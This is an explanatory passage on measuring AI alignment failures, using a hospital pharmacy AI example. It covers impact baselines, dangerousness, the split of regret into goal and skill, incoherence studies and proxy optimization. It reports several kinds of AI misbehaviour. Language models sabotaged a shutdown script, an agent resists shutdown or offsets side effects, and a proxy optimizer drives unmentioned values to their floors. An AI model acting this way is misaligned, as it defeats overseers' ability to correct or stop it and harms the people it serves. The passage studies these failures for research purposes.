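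Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid worlds. The *starting-state* baseline is the world when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. They trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes and scored them so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one.

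In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal, which it can reach just as fast without touching the sushi. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues then added penalties for making other states harder to reach or other goals harder to achieve. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change from that state. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1, since the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

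In another world the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. Without a penalty the agent scored 0.98. Under several versions of the penalty with the inaction baseline, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an unbroken vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *offsetting*. The agent did not do it with the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each change only once, at the step that causes it.

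Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes a different flaw in the stepwise baseline in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car accelerates toward its destination while a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. If the car now does nothing, it will hit the pedestrian. A forward-looking version of the penalty counts this collision when the agent accelerates, but the penalty is the same whether or not the agent later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for running the light and would probably be penalized for stopping. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither inaction baseline is satisfactory, because some offsetting is harmful, like returning the vase to the belt, and some is what people want, like braking.

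Vika proposes going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, so that it has a reason to leave the vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in those states. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

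Value loss does not have the red-light problem, provided that it counts gains as well as losses. Let $V_0(s)$ be the value to the principal of following the baseline policy from state s onward. The loss at one step is the drop from $V_0(s_t)$ to the reward the agent collects plus the discounted value of the baseline from the next state. These losses add up exactly to the value loss over the whole run:

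$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(V_0(s_t)-R_P(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V_0(s_{t+1})\Big)\right]=V_P(\pi_0)-V_P(\pi)$$

Each $V_0(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign, so only the starting value and the agent's rewards remain in the total. Suppose hitting the pedestrian has a utility of −100, and ignore discounting and the value of the trip. Accelerating produces a loss of 100, because coasting from there ends in a collision. Braking then produces a gain of 100, which brings the total back to zero. If the agent runs the light instead, the total loss stays at 100. The side-effect penalty can't cancel out an earlier step like this because it is never negative. But the calculation requires the principal's utility function, which the penalty was meant to work without.

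### Kosoy's measure of dangerousness

Kosoy points out that her criterion, low regret by the user's beliefs, gives a guarantee only if the AI can model those beliefs accurately. An AI might be unable to do that and still be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. She therefore adds a second requirement, which compares a learning algorithm with a baseline policy over a limited period.

Choose some event S that the AI could observe, such as the end of a trial or an attempt to shut it down. Then compare two composite policies. One follows the baseline until S happens and from then on follows the best policy by the user's beliefs. The other follows the learning algorithm until S and then switches to the best policy in the same way. The *dangerousness* of the algorithm with respect to S is the difference in expected utility:

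$$D_S=V_P(\pi_{\text{base}\to S})-V_P(\pi_{\text{learn}\to S})$$

If it is zero or negative, running the algorithm until S does no harm compared with the baseline.

The switch at S separates lasting harm from other harm. After S, both composites act as well as possible from the state they are in, so they repair any damage that is worth repairing. A difference in value after S can come only from the value lost in making repairs and from options that no longer exist.

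Suppose the hospital tries out two AIs for 30 days each, with staff practice as the baseline and the end of the trial as S. A careless AI does 1 worse than the staff every day and leaves a muddle in the stockroom that costs 5 to sort out. A thrifty AI does 1 better than the staff every day by canceling orders from a small manufacturer, which then closes. It was the only maker of a rare drug, so even the best policy from day 31 onward is worth 500 less. (Discounting is left out.)

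| | Loss during the trial | Loss that remains under the best policy afterwards | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless AI | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Thrifty AI | −30 | 500 | 470 |

Anyone who looked only at the trial would choose the thrifty AI. Ordinary value loss has the opposite fault, because it assumes that the AI stays in charge after the trial. Over 1,000 days the careless AI would lose at least 1,000 compared with the staff, but the hospital can avoid nearly all of this loss by replacing it after the trial.

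Dangerousness also includes the 30 that the careless AI lost before anyone replaced it, so it is not a pure measure of irreversible harm. Kosoy wants dangerousness to be low for every S, not just one chosen date, because otherwise an AI could pass the test at day 30 and do its damage on day 31.

Her main example is a user who tries to shut the AI down. The AI could comply, block the shutdown without doing permanent damage, or irreversibly harm the user. The baseline is to comply. If shutdown is best by the user's beliefs, harming the user destroys value permanently, and blocking the shutdown loses value for as long as the AI keeps blocking it. An AI with low dangerousness could therefore resist only briefly and without lasting damage.

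An AI that copies the baseline has a dangerousness of zero, so the measure sets a minimum standard for safety and gives no credit for usefulness. This is also why Kosoy thinks a low bound on dangerousness may be feasible. An AI can test whether it predicts the user's answers to a sample of questions, deviate from the baseline only where the tests show that it is safe, and otherwise do what the baseline does. She sees a difficulty if safety depends on letting AIs argue both sides of a question in front of the user, because even an AI that is certain of the user's answer can't be certain that no rebuttal would change it. The scheme also assumes that the baseline is fairly safe, so the hospital again faces the problem of the moving car.

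Kosoy later proposed a related standard, the *Hippocratic principle*, under which an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. The baseline is the user's own policy. The formal version averages how far the AI falls short of the user across the worlds the AI considers possible, counting any world where the AI does better as zero. Large gains in likely worlds therefore can't offset a disaster in an unlikely one, as they can in ordinary value loss.

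### Matching the reference to the question

Some reference policies are much easier to measure than others. The hospital can estimate the value of staff practice from its records and can run last year's program again on this year's patients. Nobody knows the best attainable policy for a real hospital, so evaluators must use the best one they have found. If the best attainable policy is worth 100 but the best one found is worth 70, the AI's measured regret is 50 instead of 80.

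| Question | Reference policy |
|---|---|
| Should the hospital hand ordering over to the AI? | What the staff would do without it |
| Should it switch off an AI that is already running? | What would really happen from today's state if it did |
| Is the AI better than leaving a job undone that nobody else would do? | Inaction |
| How much could better goals, knowledge and skill gain together? | The optimum with full knowledge |
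| Did the AI make good use of the information within its reach? | The optimum given what it could know |
| Which policy should the hospital approve today? | The optimum given what the hospital believes |
| Did an update make the AI worse? | The previous version, as a trusted base policy |
| Can the hospital afford to try the AI and change its mind? | The baseline until the trial ends, then the best policy |

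## Separating a wrong goal from poor performance

The pharmacy AI fails the hospital for two reasons. It aims for low spending when the hospital wants to treat patients, and it isn't very good at keeping spending low. A developer who wants to reduce the AI's regret of 80 needs to know how much comes from its goal and how much from its lack of skill.

### Splitting regret in two

Imagine an agent that has the AI's goal but perfect skill, and call its policy $\pi_A^*$. If π* is the best attainable policy and π is the AI's policy, adding and subtracting the principal value of $\pi_A^*$ splits the regret into two parts:

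$$V_P(\pi^*)-V_P(\pi)=\underbrace{V_P(\pi^*)-V_P(\pi_A^*)}_{\text{wrong goal}}+\underbrace{V_P(\pi_A^*)-V_P(\pi)}_{\text{poor skill}}$$

Without other rules, this agent would order nothing. Suppose the hospital now requires a small emergency stock, so that the cheapest permitted policy is worth 10, and all the other values stay the same. The wrong goal then accounts for 100 − 10 = 90 of the regret, and poor skill for 10 − 20 = −10. The second term is negative because the AI's lack of skill helps the hospital.

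The calculation also works with a different imaginary agent, one that has the hospital's goal and all of the AI's limitations. If its policy were worth 70, poor skill would account for 100 − 70 = 30 of the regret and the wrong goal for 70 − 20 = 50.

| Principal value | Perfect skill | The AI's actual skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's goal | 100 | 70 |
| AI's goal | 10 | 20 |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because a wrong goal does more damage in a skilled agent. It reduces the value to the hospital by 90 if skill is perfect and by 50 at the AI's actual skill level. Perfect skill adds 30 to the value of an agent with the hospital's goal and subtracts 10 from the value of an agent with the AI's goal. The difference is 40 in both cases and is called the interaction between goal and skill. The two splits agree only when this interaction is zero.

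Averaging the two splits gives 70 for the wrong goal and 10 for poor skill. With two causes, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It treats both causes alike. Making the AI more skilled without changing its goal would lower its value from 20 to 10, but a developer could easily take the share of 10 for poor skill to mean that a more skilled AI would serve the hospital better.

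### Does either order have priority?

For a developer, the useful order is the one in which the repairs will happen. Repairing only the goal raises the AI's value from 20 to 70, while repairing only the skill lowers it to 10. Repairing both raises it to 100 in either order, but between repairs the hospital has to use an AI with a value of either 70 or 10. That favors repairing the goal first here, though not for every AI. An AI that tried to treat patients but kept confusing drug strengths might do more harm than one that ordered very little.

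*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes two ways to divide the alignment problem that roughly match these two splits. In the *intent-competence* approach, which it attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, the developer first creates an agent that intends to do what a human wants. Competence is a separate problem, so the hospital's loss from the wrong intention is 50, the difference between the AI and an equally limited agent that means well. In the *define-optimize* approach, the developer first writes down an objective and then looks for the best behavior under it. This amounts to judging the objective by what a perfect optimizer would do with it, so the loss from the wrong objective is 90.

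The figure of 90 is the better warning if the AI's skill is likely to improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect keys and open boxes in an environment with more boxes than keys. When researchers moved it to one with more keys than boxes, it competently went on collecting keys, most of which were now useless. The paper also considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results with a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, better predictions can make the outcome worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

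### Estimating what an equally limited agent would do

Neither of the imaginary agents exists, so someone has to estimate how well it would perform. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this for an agent with the right goal and limited abilities. They test each ability separately, calculate how well the agent would do if it used all of them fully, and compare this with its actual performance:

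$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

R is the total reward on the task, $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies available to an agent with ability level c, and π₀ here picks actions at random. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly. If random orders would be worth −30 to the hospital, the pharmacy AI scores (20 + 30)/(70 + 30) = 0.5.

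The tasks involved toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one, a language model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which two blocks the model would pick for the tower if it measured as carefully as it had when estimating the height of a single block.

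Most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, performed below their own abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a worse arrangement than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring its performance up to its abilities. In another task, models had to carry out a building plan despite random errors and stray Wikipedia passages. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1 because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

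A low score does not prove that the model has a harmful goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Their method also assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together and that it tries at least as hard on the short ability tests as on the full task. If the pharmacy AI makes little effort in its ability tests, the estimate of 70 will be too low, and the evaluator will attribute too much of its regret to poor skill.

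### Why behavior alone can't settle the split

Even if the hospital knew exactly what the AI would order in every possible situation, it couldn't work out the AI's goal from this, according to a result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper is about how machines might infer human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

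They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) explains π. The proof only needs the planner that produces π for every reward function.

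Three explanations, for example, fit the pharmacy AI's orders equally well:

- The AI is a perfect planner whose goal is to place exactly the orders that it places. All 80 of its regret then comes from the wrong goal.
- It has the hospital's goal and plans badly. All 80 comes from poor skill.
- It wants to spend as much as possible, and its planner consistently does the opposite of what its goal recommends.

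Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and show that choosing the simplest one doesn't reveal an agent's goal. Each explanation pairs a goal with a planner that turns the goal into a policy. The pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. A program that generates the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the explanation that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, so that explanation is close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

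They argue, less formally, that explanations people would accept are longer because they have to include every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They propose adding assumptions that don't come from observation. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, which would be impossible unless people shared such assumptions. An evaluator might assume that if the pharmacy AI reliably gets something right when asked, it still knows it when placing an order. If the AI can explain which patients will die without insulin and still doesn't buy any, the evaluator would then blame its goal.

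Looking inside the agent can also help tell a wrong goal from poor performance. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money, or she may want her opponent to win, to flatter him. These goals are opposites, but either could lead her to call, depending on how she judges his hand. If she calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If she goes by her opponent's confident behavior and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants him to win. But it is hard to know whether a part of her brain, or of a program, really represents "likely to win".

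*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using probes that decode an agent's plans and its beliefs about its surroundings from its internal activity. Evaluators can then check whether the agent's actions make sense given what it appears to believe. An agent that walks into a wall because its internal map shows the wall in the wrong place has a different problem from one that has stopped heading for the goal.

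A third approach is to change the situation and see whether the failure disappears. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which language models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that the resistance largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This is strong evidence that the models had misunderstood what people wanted, but it relies on an assumption about how they respond to clear instructions. The theorem also covers behavior in tests, so an agent that hid its goal whenever instructions were explicit would fit the same results.

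### Do consistent errors reveal a wrong goal?

A wrong goal should push an agent in the same direction every time, whereas mistakes from poor performance should vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) therefore asked language models the same question many times and split their error into *bias*, how far the average answer is from the correct one, and *variance*, how much the answers scatter around their average.

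Suppose the right order is 100 boxes. An AI that always orders 80 has an average squared error of 20² = 400, all of it from bias. An AI that orders 80 or 120 with equal chance has the same average squared error, but its average order is exactly right, so all of its error is variance. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues calculate the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}$$

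They generally took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs that a model had to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family in several sizes.

Errors were more inconsistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer samples were more inconsistent, although they were about as accurate. When several answers were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

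Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but slightly less consistent on the hardest questions, where the results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post about the work contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment".

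This treats bias as a sign of a wrong goal, but ignorance can cause bias too. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, running with little reasoning. They asked how many blue golf balls a juggler with 168 balls has if half are golf balls and 2/7 of those are blue. The correct answer is 24, but the model answered 12. About 82% of its failures on variants of this problem involved the fraction 2/7. Taking a majority vote over more samples filtered out random slips but left errors like this one. The model consistently gets 2/7 of 84 wrong, which gives no reason to infer that it has a wrong goal.

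The same objection applies to the experiment with imitating networks. In a forum post, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) points out that the smaller networks had more bias because they couldn't follow the program they were copying, not because they had a different goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's average behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. They believe the second gap wasn't meaningful in their tasks, but they worry that it would account for most of the errors of very capable models with badly chosen objectives. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about an AI like the one in the pharmacy, whose training objective is wrong.

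A wrong goal should also leave a pattern across questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, writes the error of the k-th answer to question j as

$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}$$

where μ is the model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low, $c_j$ is an extra error that all its answers to question j share, and $u_{jk}$ varies from answer to answer. Suppose the pharmacy AI always orders too little insulin and too many bandages. Each product considered alone shows bias, but the errors may cancel out overall. A goal of low spending predicts something more specific, namely that the AI will order too little of expensive products in particular. Bias measured one question at a time can't distinguish this from a collection of unrelated mistakes.

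A wrong goal can also cause inconsistent errors. If two suppliers charge the same, a pharmacy AI whose only goal is to keep spending low may choose between them at random, even though one often delivers late. Graham and colleagues call this *indifference* and list it, along with ambiguous questions, as a reason even a perfectly coherent agent might vary its answers.

They also found a problem in the way the error-incoherence score works on multiple-choice questions. Let $p_g$ be the fraction of samples that give the right answer and $p_m$ the fraction that give the model's most common answer. In the standard format, where each sample is a single letter, the score for one question is approximately

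$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

If a model gives the right answer eight times out of nine, the two fractions are equal and the score is 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, the score is (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125. The model that is usually right therefore looks far more incoherent than the one that is usually wrong. Hägele and colleagues report similar results when they measure error by squared differences between probabilities, but that measure gives nearly the same scores in this example, about 0.89 and 0.11.

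This affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Questions that a weak model always gets wrong in the same way add to its total error without adding variance, which keeps its score low. A stronger model gets more of those questions right, so its score can rise even if it changes its answers less often. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the data for three open-weight model families with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

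The link with longer reasoning has held up better, though its cause is unclear. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer chains of argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test of how many failures involve values. Researchers would remind the model of the relevant instructions just before it acts, and separately give it a chance to ask for more information. Only failures that persisted despite both changes would count as problems with its values, and the post predicts that few would. A reply on behalf of Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism, including that the first version overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency".

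Graham and colleagues also tested newer models with a different method. They wrote 175 short questions chosen so that ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain a contradiction, asked each one 20 times, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, held an average of about 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow bad behavior were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Another, trained on biographical details that match Adolf Hitler's, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" For models like these, "perfect pursuit of the AI's own goal" may not describe any particular policy, in which case the split that relies on it would have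 no definite value.

### When to delegate to an imperfect agent

The hospital can decide whether to use the AI for ordering by comparing the AI's 20 with the staff's 60, without splitting the regret. But it often has to decide before it has a record of the AI's orders, so it must predict them from what it knows about the AI. Herrmann and colleagues model this decision with three factors: how well the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its *reach*, meaning which decisions and options are open to it. They assume that the agent always chooses what it expects to be best by its own values, so their model can represent poor skill only as inaccurate beliefs.

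Even an agent with exactly the right values must pass a demanding test before a principal should trust it with every possible decision. Herrmann and colleagues call the condition *total trust*. If the principal learns only that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must then expect the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}_A(X)\ge t\right]\ge t$$

This has to hold for every quantity and every threshold, but a single kind of decision requires much less. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. Bob shares her values, and his estimate of the chance of rain will be either 60% or 40%. Alice thinks he is far too cautious, because she is certain that it will rain if his estimate is 60% and that it won't if his estimate is 40%.

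Alice should let Bob decide whether to buy the ticket, whatever its price. Below 40 cents they would both buy it, and above 60 cents neither would. In between, Bob buys only when it will rain. Yet she would still disagree with him about some tickets. If the price were 90 cents and she knew that his estimate was 60%, she would want to buy and he would refuse.

Suppose the possible offers also include a 90-cent ticket that is valid only if Bob's estimate is 60%, with a full refund otherwise. If Alice bought it, she would expect to gain 10 cents half the time and lose nothing the other half. Bob would turn it down, because at 60% he expects to lose 30 cents. A single offer like this makes it irrational for Alice to leave every decision to Bob. An agent that she can trust with everything must do at least as well as she would, even on the decisions where its judgment is worst.

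Differences in values make the condition even harder to meet, and Herrmann and colleagues show that coming to share the agent's preferences also constrains the principal's beliefs. If she learns that the agent thinks one event is more likely than another, she must think it at least as likely as the other. For a limited job, by contrast, she can weigh the agent's mistakes by how often they are likely to come up and how much harm they would do. The pharmacy AI's goal of low spending might do almost no harm when it orders bandages, which are cheap, but a great deal when it orders cancer drugs.

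Reach matters because a capable agent changes which decisions arise. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up and both choose sensibly, Alice earns an average of about 0.67 and Bob 1.90. Even if Bob kept a fee of 1 for himself, which would make him misaligned, Alice would still do better by delegating to him.

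Greater reach can also make delegation worse. An AI that negotiates with hundreds of suppliers overnight may find prices the staff would never see, but it may also be able to sign a five-year contract that no buyer was authorized to sign. The hospital can't use its records of past orders to predict how the AI would handle that decision, because the staff never faced it.

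## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The pharmacy AI's goal of low spending, like most practical objectives, leaves out much of what its principal values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to work out when optimizing an incomplete objective makes the principal worse off, and by how much.

### The model

The model describes the world with L numbers, $s_1$ to $s_L$, one for each *attribute* that the principal values. For the hospital, these might include money saved, medicine in stock and free staff time. The other parts of the model are:

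- a utility function U, which rises whenever any attribute rises;
- a resource constraint: a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so that with a fixed budget the hospital eventually can't stock more medicine without saving less;
- a floor $b_i$ for each attribute, the lowest level it can reach;
- a proxy objective, which rises with each of the J attributes it mentions and ignores the others, where J is smaller than L;
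- an agent that starts from some initial state and gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps rising forever if it has no maximum.

The model leaves open which route the agent takes. A result that holds for every route therefore applies to any method of optimization.

### Unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 shows that if the agent's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value.

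To prove this, suppose the pharmacy AI has settled on a state where the stock of medicine is still above its floor. Cutting the stock slightly would free some money, which the AI could add to savings. This would raise the proxy, which includes savings but not stock. So the state did not maximize the proxy, and an agent that keeps improving the proxy would not have stopped there.

Suppose the only attributes are savings $s_1$ and medicine $s_2$, with the constraint $s_1+s_2\le 2$, and the AI maximizes $s_1$. By Theorem 1, it pushes $s_2$ down to its floor and puts everything else into $s_1$. Whether the hospital loses anything depends on its utility function and on the floor.

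| Hospital's utility | Best possible | AI's result, floor of 0 for $s_2$ | AI's result, floor of −5 for $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-e^{-s_1}-e^{-s_2}$ | −0.74 | −1.14 | −148 |
| $s_1+s_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The utility function in the top row has diminishing returns, so the hospital does best with 1 of each attribute. With a floor of 0, the AI ends at (2, 0), which is only moderately worse. With a floor of −5, it ends at (7, −5). Raising savings from 2 to 7 adds about 0.13 to the hospital's utility, but lowering medicine from 0 to −5 subtracts about 147. The lower floor might represent an AI that can sell the hospital's refrigerators and emergency stocks as well as withhold orders.

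In the bottom row, one unit of savings always makes up for one unit of medicine. The AI still cuts medicine to its minimum, but the hospital loses no value.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 identifies what separates the two rows. The condition is that for every number u, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is *compact*, meaning that it includes its own boundary and that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within it. The set ignores the floors. Roughly, the condition holds if changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

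Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any utility level u, however low, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy leaves out, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring the principal's utility down to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

The top row of the table, with u = −10, illustrates why the condition is sufficient. Every possible state worth at least −10 to the hospital has $s_2$ above about −2.3, because $e^{2.3}$ is about 10. Compactness ensures that one of these acceptable states has the highest proxy value among them. If the floor is below −2.3, the AI can move a little more from medicine to savings and reach a state with a higher proxy value than any acceptable state. Once the proxy is above that maximum, the AI can't return to an acceptable state without lowering it. The same reasoning works for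 u = −1,000, which needs a floor below about −6.9.

Conversely, if the condition fails, there is a route along which some attribute goes to infinity or minus infinity while utility keeps returning to u or more, and one can construct an incomplete proxy that leads an agent along it. In the bottom row of the table, the route runs through (7, −5) and (1,002, −1,000), and the hospital's utility is 2 at every point on it.

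If the condition fails, that only means at least one incomplete proxy avoids unlimited loss. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and utility x + 2y. The condition fails, and maximizing y alone also maximizes utility. But an agent that maximized x alone would leave the principal with a utility of 5 plus the minimum allowed value of y, which can be arbitrarily low.

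Which utility functions meet the condition? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a partial answer in terms of *sensitivity*, the utility that an attribute adds per unit of resources:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The condition provably holds if each attribute's sensitivity declines to zero as the attribute grows, U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the resource cost of a little more of any attribute never falls below some positive minimum. Diminishing returns are therefore the main cause of unlimited loss in the model. At (7, −5), the hospital's sensitivity is about 0.001 to savings and about 148 to medicine, but the AI would still trade medicine for savings.

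### A recommender whose losses are limited

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers use a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement.

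Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts diverse and healthy but earns little. The table shows one route the agent could take.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete proxy works well for the first part of the route, so a company that tested the system halfway might conclude that the proxy was good. The worst trade-off comes at the end, where gaining the last 0.14 of proxy value lowers utility by about 1.9.

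The final loss is 5.9 relative to the best state and 1.9 relative to the start. Lower floors would not increase either figure, because the square of an attribute rises with the attribute only when it is positive. Moving diversity from −1 to −2 would use more resources instead of freeing them, so the agent has no reason to go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its constraint does not increase everywhere, as their model requires.

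Neth uses a constraint that does increase everywhere, $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The utility is x + y, but the proxy includes only x. If y can't fall below 0, an agent that maximizes the proxy ends with a utility of about 4.25, when the best possible is about 6.64. If y can fall as low as −100, the agent ends with about −96.

### Mentioning everything is not enough

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy helps only if their weights are about right. Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The agent then ends with 9.85 of revenue and just under 1 of each other attribute, for a utility of 12.8. That is lower than the 14.1 it gets with the proxy that leaves out diversity and well-being.

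Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an agent whose proxy rises with every attribute always ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Which point it reaches depends on the weights, and for every point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads there. The worst case is therefore the frontier point that the principal likes least. For the recommender, this is revenue and nothing else, worth 10.

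Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant's kitchen and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and they leave open how likely training is to produce one.

### Do attributes really compete?

Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that less of one attribute always makes room for more of another. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper complained that it relies heavily on its assumptions about strictly increasing functions. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). A pharmacy AI that keeps accurate records of expiry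 dates will waste less money and give patients fresher medicine, even if its goal mentions only the money.

A single action usually affects many attributes at once. A weak agent may find no way to save money without also keeping the stockroom in order, but a stronger agent may find one. A proxy that rewards only savings can therefore be safe for one agent and harmful for its successor.

Research on training language models gives mixed evidence about whether attributes compete. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding only correct final answers. This leaves out *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In an experiment with the model Qwen3-8B, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that such training raised average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made the model overconfident even when it was wrong. Existing methods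 for improving calibration made the model less accurate, as expected if calibration and accuracy compete.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also found that rewarding only correctness made calibration substantially worse on new kinds of tasks. Adding a reward term that penalized misplaced confidence improved calibration substantially, and the model was just as accurate on problems like those it had trained on. An attribute can therefore get worse simply because the objective omits it, even if the agent gains nothing by sacrificing it.

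### How far do real agents go?

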